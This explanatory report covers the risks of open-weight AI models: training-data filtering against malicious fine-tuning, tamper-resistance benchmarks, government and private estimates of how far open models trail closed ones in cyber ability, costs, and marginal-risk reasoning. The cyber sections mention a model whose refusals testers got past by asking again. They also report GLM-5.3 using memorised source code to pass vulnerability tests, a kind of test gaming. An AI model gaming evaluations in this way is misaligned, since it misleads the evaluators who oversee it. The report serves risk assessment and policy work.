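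In a 2025 study, *Deep Ignorance*, UK AISI worked with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford to filter documents related to biological risks out of models' training data. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on harmful material. According to UK AISI, filtering could be more than ten times as effective against this attack as defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance.

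Casper and colleagues report that the protection from filtering lasted for thousands of steps of further training. In each step, the computer adjusts the weights a little after processing a batch of examples. Many defences added after training disappear within a few steps. An attacker can still retrain a filtered model, but the attack is slower and more expensive, and the attacker has to collect suitable material first.

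The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. A developer that wants its model to be good at medicine may be reluctant to lose these, even if the average score on unrelated tests stays the same.

A more basic weakness of filtering is that it removes facts but leaves the model able to read and reason. A user can supply the missing information in the prompt or let the model find it on the web. The model can then explain a dangerous document, apply it to the user's problem and suggest what to do when a step goes wrong.

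How much this weakens the protection depends on the attacker. A virologist may already have the right papers and want help applying them, whereas a novice may not know which papers to look for. A filtered model that scores low on its own might therefore still help the virologist, so an evaluator should test it three ways: on its own, with web search, and with relevant documents that an expert has chosen.

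OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. It had removed some harmful material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biology data. To see whether this had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data hadn't been reduced this way. After both models had the same training to remove refusals, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict.

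The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. A model trained on half as much material about a subject may still learn it, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove all the relevant material. Larger models may also need stricter filtering, because they can learn more from each document that gets through, but researchers don't yet know whether they do. Casper and colleagues conclude that success may depend on the details of the filtering, which developers often don't publish.

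Casper and colleagues report that the approach works best when developers remove data about whole fields of science or engineering. It has provided little lasting protection against simpler behaviours, such as writing abusive text. Hacking is an especially difficult case because a model that can't recognise software flaws can't help people repair them. Filtering out what the hospital gang needs might also make the model useless to the hospital's technicians.

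Governments can't add this protection when they test a finished model, because the developer has to decide on it before training. Correcting a mistake may mean retraining the model from scratch. An evaluator can ask what the developer filtered and check whether the model lacks that knowledge, but the check has to include trying to teach the model what was filtered out.

### How often developers test modified versions

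Such tests are still rare. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (RAND, May 2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that most existing methods were designed for closed models and miss the particular risks of open ones. They propose "proportional evaluation", which has four criteria (PE1 to PE4). Only one of the 37 families met all four, and most met none.

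A government therefore usually can't rely on the developer to have done this testing, although this doesn't show that the other 36 families are dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes testing under malicious fine-tuning as uncommon, and adds that nobody yet has a rigorous way to estimate the worst case.

Few developers seem to have built much tamper resistance into their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) listed several open-weight releases, including Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3, as having no tamper-resistant safeguards.

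Developers have no agreed way to test tamper resistance. Researchers have used different attacks, assumed different attackers and measured success differently, so a defence that looks strong in one paper may fail in another. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this by putting models through the same set of attacks, which makes their results comparable. Its first comparison covered 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. However, developers could learn to build defences that withstand those nine kinds but fail against others.

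Z.ai has since endorsed a stricter standard than the one CAISI applied to GLM-5.2, in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation (Tse and colleagues). The two organisations recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after modifying it, and they treat testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before release. If Z.ai follows this advice, evaluators will be able to ask for the test results, the budget it assumed and the attacks it tried. They can run the tests themselves on models Z.ai has already published.

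## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Evaluators often describe an open-weight model's capability by its **lag**, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. Estimates from 2026 range from about three months to about eight. They differ partly because a model can be further behind in one subject than in another, and partly because people calculate lag in different ways.

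### Two ways to calculate a lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to find a closed model that scores about the same as the open-weight one and count the months between their release dates. UK AISI does this. On its narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so the lag was four months.

To measure how far an open-weight model trails closed ones, evaluators have to compare it with a closed model that was among the best when it came out. Suppose a company releases a cheap model in May that is only as good as its flagship from the previous October. An open-weight model that equals both in June is eight months behind, but would seem one month behind if evaluators compared it with the cheap model.

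The other way is to compare trend lines. CAISI scores every model and plots the scores against release dates. It then fits one straight line to the American models that beat every earlier American model, and another to the Chinese models that beat every earlier Chinese one. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag. One unusually good or bad model has less effect on this result, but the method assumes steady progress.

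CAISI's lines also compare countries rather than open and closed models. This makes little difference at the frontier, because the leading American models are closed and the leading Chinese models in CAISI's reports are open-weight. But open-weight American models such as gpt-oss don't appear on the open side of the comparison.

Both methods measure the gap in time rather than in ability. Suppose the best open-weight model is 240 points behind the best closed model on some scale. Its lag is eight months if the best closed models have been gaining 30 points a month, but only four months if they have been gaining 60. The lag can therefore shrink because closed models are improving faster, even if open-weight models are as far behind in ability as before.

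### Combining many tests into one score

CAISI's scores come from **item response theory**, a method that statisticians developed for exams. When many students answer many questions, the results can be used to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats AI models as the students and test tasks as the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's probability of solving the task is:

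**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

When a model's ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, the model succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a given increase in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales its scores so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten.

An increase of 200 points multiplies the odds by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1 to 1. A model with 200 more points has odds of 3.2 to 1, which is a chance of 3.2 / 4.2, or about 76%. The same increase matters less on tasks that a model nearly always solves:

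| Chance of solving a task | With 200 more points | With 400 more points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 53% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

CAISI (2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and gave it 800 points, compared with 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. These scores imply that on a task V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

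This method works better than a plain average when models haven't all taken the same tests. However, CAISI uses its simplest version, which gives each model a single ability score and assumes that the same tasks are hard for all models. V4 Pro doesn't fit that assumption very well. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, but solved an estimated 32% of a set of difficult hacking exercises, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6.

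The overall score covers cyber, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, weighted equally in the V4 Pro evaluation, so only a fifth of that score concerns hacking. Someone worried about a gang hacking hospitals needs the separate cyber score, which CAISI began reporting with GLM-5.2.

### CAISI's first reports on Chinese models

In its first comparison, published on 30 September 2025, CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, but it didn't calculate a lag. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

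The report had a political purpose from the start. President Trump had told CAISI in his AI Action Plan to evaluate leading Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the results to argue for American technology. He said that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

Lutnick's description fits some results much better than others. On Cybench, the set of 40 hacking puzzles, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-5 scored 89.8% and V3.1 scored 89%. Whether a foreign model is dangerous to rely on is a separate question from whether it is behind. CAISI found security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, but a larger lag would make a model less useful to criminals.

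In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 6 November. It was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but CAISI called it only a modest improvement on V3.1. On Cybench it scored 40%, the same as V3.1. On CVE-Bench, another hacking test, it scored 50.5%, up from 36.7%, and a gain of 13.8 percentage points is more than modest. Kimi K2 Thinking still scored below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on both tests, and below OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on Cybench. CAISI again did not state the lag in months.

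In its evaluation of V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed similarly to GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested a smaller gap, putting V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

### Whose tests to believe

Most of the disagreement over V4 Pro comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose the ones in its technical report, and CAISI used several that DeepSeek hadn't reported. The table shows some of CAISI's results.

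| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
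| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking exercises | 71% | 46% | 32% |

On the first three tests, V4 Pro is close to Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead. Nearly all of its deficit comes from the last three. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks it used are also non-public. Critics could object that outsiders can't check whether PortBench is fair, and that a US government agency has a reason to want American models to do better.

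But keeping the tests private stops developers from training on the answers. CAISI also says it committed to its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones DeepSeek did well on. As with GLM-5.2, CAISI checked its setup by reproducing one of the developer's own results.

Committing to the tests in advance doesn't guarantee a balanced selection. But the ARC-AGI-2 tasks come from an independent foundation, and CTF-Archive-Diamond is based on exercises from a platform that Arizona State University developed. V4 Pro did much worse than Opus 4.6 on both, so the result doesn't depend only on PortBench. The result is fairly strong evidence that V4 Pro was more than two months behind, though the eight-month estimate would change with a different mix of tests.

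### GLM-5.2 narrows the gap

In an assessment finished on 8 July 2026, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Measured from those releases, GLM-5.2 trailed by about six months overall and four months in cyber.

CAISI's private software test, PortBench, suggested that GLM-5.2 was weaker at coding than Z.ai had claimed. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8. CAISI also found it significantly worse than Opus 4.6.

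Open-weight models were four months behind in cyber, but the difference in ability was large because closed models had improved so much in that time. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, while the closed models GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored 40.7% and 57.2%.

UK AISI published its own comparison in July, in which it estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In its earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had found lags of 6 to 10 months.

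| | Narrow cyber tasks | "The Last Ones" cyber range |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Similar to Opus 4.5, slightly less than 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar to Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

The bottom-right result doesn't really fit the institute's range of 4 to 7 months. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models for cyber when it came out, so V4 Pro trailed the best closed models by more than 7 months on this test.

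GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty on the narrow tasks. These matches held when the institute used its full set of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per task, 20 times the usual limit. On the range "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. The institute regards its range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and many narrow tasks.

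It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Safeguards were hardly an obstacle. V4 Pro refused some narrow tasks, mostly about working out how a program functions without its source code, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

### What the models cost to run

At the developers' advertised prices, the open-weight models were much cheaper than the closed models they matched. UK AISI estimated the cost of a full-length run on a cyber range and the cost of narrow tasks that both models in each pair always solved. The lower price could matter as much as a few months of progress to an attacker who can afford only a few attempts with a closed model.

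| Model | Full-length run on a cyber range | Per narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

One run with Opus 4.5 costs as much as 71 runs with V4 Pro. The extra runs help only with tasks V4 Pro can sometimes complete, since repeated attempts are no use if the model always gets stuck at the same place. The per-task cost figures also exclude every task that either model failed even once, so they are a poor guide to the cost of difficult attacks. The institute used other hosting companies for the open-weight models, so actual prices may differ.

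CAISI's comparisons make DeepSeek look much less cheap. In 2025, CAISI reported that an American model, GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* pointed out that this conclusion rested on comparing the very large V3.1 with a single, relatively small model.

For V4 Pro, CAISI again compared costs with only one model, GPT-5.4 mini, after excluding American models that did significantly worse on public tests or cost significantly more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven tests compared, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. UK AISI found V4 Pro about 45 times cheaper per task than Opus 4.5.

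CAISI's decision to exclude the expensive American models from its price comparison makes sense for a buyer who wants the cheapest model that can do a job, though someone could object that it favored the finding that American models were competitive on price. GPT-5.4 mini had a similar overall score to V4 Pro and matched its 32% on the hacking exercises. If a small closed model could do the same work, the comparison with Opus 4.5 exaggerates how much an attacker would save by choosing V4 Pro. That comparison is still relevant to an attacker who can't use closed models because their providers would notice.

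Running a model also requires hardware that renting one does not. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.2 and its successor are built on a base model with about 700 billion weights. Even the compressed version that CAISI tested takes up about 700 gigabytes. To run it, the hospital gang would need a powerful server or a hosting company that didn't vet its customers.

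### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released its next large model, Kimi K3, as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and published preliminary results on 23 July. They ran only a few of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They updated the results page on 12 August.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
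|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Browser flaws with full code execution | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete runs | Not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution, the highest milestone on ExploitBench, on any of the 41 flaws tested. Its true success rate on flaws of the same kind could still be as high as about 9%. It completed one of its ten runs on "The Last Ones", so its true success rate there could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The completed run does show that Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network by itself once it has access.

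The two institutes didn't convert these results into a lag, and the length of the lag would depend on which result they used. Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 steps on "The Last Ones", so Kimi K3 would be about five months behind by average steps. The lag would be closer to three months if measured from the first time a model finished the whole attack, which Mythos Preview did in April.

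CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on its scale of cyber ability, but had to estimate its position from ExploitBench alone. The score therefore reflects only the model's skill at exploiting browser flaws, and it has a wider margin of error than other models' scores, which draw on more tests.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for about two weeks to do more safety work. In the company's own tests, the model was much better at hacking than GLM-5.2. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* gives an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, another test of exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks within a two-hour limit, up from 29.

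Public bodies found large gains too. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超*, 2026). In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber so far and estimated that it was about four months behind leading American systems, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*.

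Anthropic's results point to a similar lag. In its tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, Reuters reports. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes both GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview as strong at building complete attacks without help. Mythos Preview dates from April, four months before GLM-5.3. Anthropic isn't a neutral judge, since it competes with Z.ai and had restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the danger. Still, its result agrees with CAISI's.

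Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra, found a larger difference. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment with slightly different tests. In Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), Irregular compares GLM-5.3's results to a progression that began among closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. Irregular didn't calculate a lag.

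How much of the test code a model remembers could also affect any of these comparisons. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, remembering the original code helped the model, which could compare it with the altered version. Closed models do this too, but if an open-weight model remembers more of the code than the closed model it is compared with, its lag will look shorter than it is.

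The Israeli security company A Security avoided this problem by building new web applications for its test, each with 14 planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. GLM-5.3, also open-weight, found 86%, the same as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

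However, the winner led by only one flaw per run, since 93% of 14 flaws is 13 and 86% is 12, and each model had only three runs. The test also left out Anthropic's models. It still suggests that open-weight models can match some good closed models on limited tasks when a security company supplies the scaffold.

### Why the estimates disagree

Several private groups have also published estimates of the lag. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a cyber index that combines different tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on this index, scored about as high as closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

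Epoch estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months in general abilities. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports this estimate alongside one of 4.4 months from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla based its figure on METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief described its report as partly advocacy.

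Most recently, Raschka counted the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had set (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). On 3 December, he put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

| Source | Open-weight model | What the estimate covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | About 8 months |
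| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, in Reuters | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Leading open-weight models | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Earlier frontier scores | 93 days |

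CAISI puts V4 Pro eight months behind across five subjects, while UK AISI puts it five months behind on short hacking exercises, so the two figures mostly measure different things. UK AISI found a longer lag, of more than seven months, on the long attack in "The Last Ones". V4 Pro seems to do best on short, self-contained problems, so an evaluator who uses many of those will find a shorter lag.

Evidence conflicts on whether open-weight models trail further in cyber than in other subjects. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber than overall, but Epoch estimates that open-weight models lag by four months in general and six to seven in cyber. The two organisations use different tests and partly different models, so one may have harder cyber tests. Until someone identifies which tests cause the difference, it would be unwise to assume that the gap in cyber is larger or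 smaller than in other subjects.

The same institution can get different scores on the same test. CAISI's July assessment gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, while the joint assessment two weeks later gave it 24%, close to Z.ai's figure of 24.4%. CAISI doesn't explain the difference, but it had rebuilt the test in its own software for the earlier figure, so a change in the setup is one possible cause. The 2.6-point difference is small compared with Mythos Preview's lead of more than 30 points, but it is about a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

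The gap also depends on which open-weight model is used. Most of these figures describe the best one available, which few people can run themselves. Mozilla's suggested setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips. On the general index that Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below. A gang that uses only its own computer may therefore be much more than four months behind.

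### What a lag leaves out

UK AISI warns that its result for GLM-5.2 doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the sudden improvement it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos in Anthropic's tests soon afterwards, but by then closed models had improved again. For example, Help Net Security reported that GPT-6 Astra solved the hardened range "Zero Energy". The lag of earlier models doesn't show how long an open-weight model will need to do the same.

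Open-weight models could overtake closed ones within a year, but recent trends are a poor reason to expect it, because they rest on a few data points from a period of rapid change. By Mozilla's calculation, the length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. A gap of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling for closed models, and open-weight models would gain about 0.075 of a doubling on them each month. If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months.

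The cyber estimates also can't be applied to biology or fraud. Some of the general tests include biology, but only ordinary science questions. On GPQA-Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, but the test doesn't cover the practical troubleshooting that might help someone grow a dangerous virus, so these scores don't rule out a lag there. CAISI also asked sensitive biology questions, but it didn't grade the answers for accuracy, so they can't be used to estimate a lag in biology either.

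Finally, a lag applies only to the version that evaluators tested, and a modified version may be much better. In its description of *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from further training. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so in principle someone else with enough computing power, skill and suitable training exercises could have used them to build a model with hacking abilities similar to GLM-5.3's.

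Few groups could have done this. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss better at hacking barely worked, so a small amount of extra training may not be enough. But a wealthy state might have the people and computers to do what Z.ai did, and it would have no reason to publish the resulting model. CAISI and UK AISI couldn't have accounted for such a model when they calculated GLM-5.2's lags in July.

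## Marginal risk: what a release adds to what is already available

A developer that is about to publish a model's weights can't take back the models other companies have already published. Its decision affects only the difference one more model makes, which is the release's **marginal risk**:

**marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it**

Testing a modified version of the model helps evaluators estimate the risk if the model is released. To estimate the risk if it is not released, they also have to work out what attackers would use instead.

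### What attackers would use instead

The ransomware gangs in the earlier example caused $10 million of harm a year without AI and $28.8 million with unrestricted use of a capable model. Suppose a developer wants to publish that model. The table uses illustrative figures to compare publishing it with four scenarios in which the developer doesn't.

| What the gangs would have without the release | Yearly harm without it | Marginal risk |
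|---|---|---|
| Search engines and other ordinary tools | $10 million | $18.8 million |
| Those tools and an equally capable closed model, whose safeguards they get past a quarter of the time | $14.7 million | $14.1 million |
| Those tools and an older, slightly weaker open-weight model | $24 million | $4.8 million |
| The older open-weight model now, and an equally capable one from another company in three months | $27.6 million | $1.2 million |

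In the last row, the release only gives the gangs a better model three months early. The developer could quote $1.2 million and a critic $18.8 million, and both figures would be calculated correctly.

A government that wants to know how much AI has worsened ransomware needs the first row. For a decision about one release, the baseline should include everything else the gangs can get, so the third row is the better guide if a model like the one it describes exists.

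The last row relies on the developer's forecast that an equally capable model will soon be available. The forecast may well be right, since open-weight models have recently matched closed ones within about three to eight months. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that this reasoning could lead every company to behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to. If three developers each publish because they expect the other two to publish soon, all three forecasts come true, even though all three might otherwise have waited.

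Developers often don't make clear which baseline they are using. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about whether the baseline was a world without modern AI or one that includes the riskiest models already available.

### Where the idea came from

By early 2024, researchers had shown that open language models could give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics. The same information was on the internet, so it was unclear whether the models had made anyone more dangerous. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring how much risk open models add beyond that of closed models and older technology. Some of its 25 authors worked for organisations with an interest in open models, including Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face.

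Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk. An analyst describes the threat, the risk that exists without open models, and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily people could defend against any added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps, six were incomplete. Those six couldn't show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, though this didn't mean they were wrong.

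Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to two kinds of misuse. They rated the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers already had free tools for this and there was no evidence that they had succeeded with open models. They rated the marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people as considerable. Photo-editing software could already produce these images, but open image models made it much easier for people without editing skills, and users could adapt a model to depict a particular person.

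The low rating for software flaws applies to the models of early 2024. In A Security's 2026 test, an open-weight DeepSeek model found nearly all the planted flaws. An analyst could no longer assume that open models add little to the older tools, although the test doesn't show that criminals are using such models successfully.

The US government adopted the idea in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a July report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency. President Biden had requested it in his 2023 executive order on AI, and the agency received 332 public comments. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

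1. Open weights create more of the risk than closed models do.
2. Large, general-purpose models create more of it than smaller models or other technology, such as search engines.
3. Future releases would add to the risk from weights that are already public.

NTIA concluded that the evidence didn't justify restricting open weights, but also didn't show that restrictions would never be appropriate. It advised the government to be ready to act and to monitor the risks, partly by measuring how long open models take to catch up with closed ones.

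NTIA also saw that waiting for evidence could mean getting proof of a dangerous ability only after somebody had released a model that had it. In 2024 it wrote that no existing model gave people more help with biological and chemical weapons than the internet did, but this assessment quickly became outdated. The UK AI Security Institute has since found that AI helps novices write laboratory protocols, although Active Site's trial found no clear effect on completing the laboratory work itself.

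President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. CAISI, which is in the same department as NTIA, now measures the lag, but agreement on when to publish weights has been slower. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common standard, so one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

### The case for the measure

Supporters of measuring marginal risk say it stops regulators from blaming a model for risks that exist anyway. If a gang attacking a hospital can get the same phishing email from an older model, banning the new one won't protect the hospital, but will deprive it of any improvements in the new model. NTIA similarly argues that governments shouldn't restrict open models more tightly than alternatives with a similar balance of benefits and risks.

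NTIA assessed benefits the same way, counting only those a release adds to what is already available. Otherwise, a developer could credit its release with all the benefits of open models for privacy and research while counting only the risk the release adds.

Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. Evaluators can compare two models by giving them the same hacking tasks, but they have few past disasters from which to estimate total risk. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *MARIA* for comparing an AI system with the process it would replace, because the outcomes needed to judge either one directly may be delayed, expensive to observe or unknowable.

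Even supporters of measuring marginal risk don't claim that it can settle whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues note that their framework can't weigh added benefits against added risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of. NTIA adds that distributing an unsafe model isn't wise just because another one already exists.

### Two releases with the same score

Suppose two models get the same score on a hacking test. One developer publishes its model in March, when the only equally good model is a closed one with strong safeguards. The other publishes in June, when anyone can already download the March model.

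Before March, the gangs could get past the closed model's safeguards only a quarter of the time, so they caused $14.7 million of harm a year. The March release removes that obstacle and raises the figure to $28.8 million, so its marginal risk is $14.1 million a year. The June release would get the same test scores as the March release, but it adds almost no risk because the gangs already have a model that does the same work.

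GLM-5.3 was more like the March model. It came close to Anthropic's restricted Mythos in hacking tests, and before its release criminals couldn't download anything as capable. Another open-weight model that only matched GLM-5.3 would add much less risk.

The harm the March release adds depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. If the gangs could get past them 90% of the time, they would already be causing about $26.9 million of harm, and the March release would add only $1.9 million. Kapoor and colleagues therefore advise analysts to examine the closed model's safeguards instead of assuming they work.

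The June model could also add more than its score suggests if it runs on a laptop while the March model needs a room full of specialised chips. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists three other conditions that must hold for a second model to add nothing to misuse. Attackers must know about the first model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues consider the last unlikely to hold, since one model may be good at a step where the other fails.

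### When each developer can blame the others

Now suppose both developers publish on the same day. If only one had published, the gangs would still have had an equally good model, so each release has a marginal risk of about zero, even though the two together add $14.1 million.

Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who gets cancer from asbestos after working in five mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some countries would still hold every owner liable.

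This problem could arise under Meta's 2025 safety framework, in which a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, that wording would put two models below the threshold if each made the same attack possible.

*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the concept justifies unacceptable risk-taking. It argues that, because there are only three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. That estimate would be right if each developer caused a separate part of the harm. But when their models are interchangeable, each developer's marginal risk can be close to zero however large the total is, which is arguably a stronger reason not to rely on marginal risk alone.

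### How small increases add up

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large one, even if each release looks acceptable. Kapoor and Bommasani were in the report's writing group.

If a government accepts any release that raises expected harm by no more than 10% over its current level, ten releases can multiply expected harm by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Expected harm of $10 million a year could grow to $25.9 million without any release breaking the rule.

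The increases also grow in absolute terms. The first release adds $1 million and the tenth adds about $2.4 million, because it adds 10% to a larger amount. For this reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people.

Ten releases wouldn't necessarily have this effect. A gang that already succeeds in most of its attacks has little room to improve, and hospitals may strengthen their defences. But a rule based only on the latest increase wouldn't reveal whether either was true.

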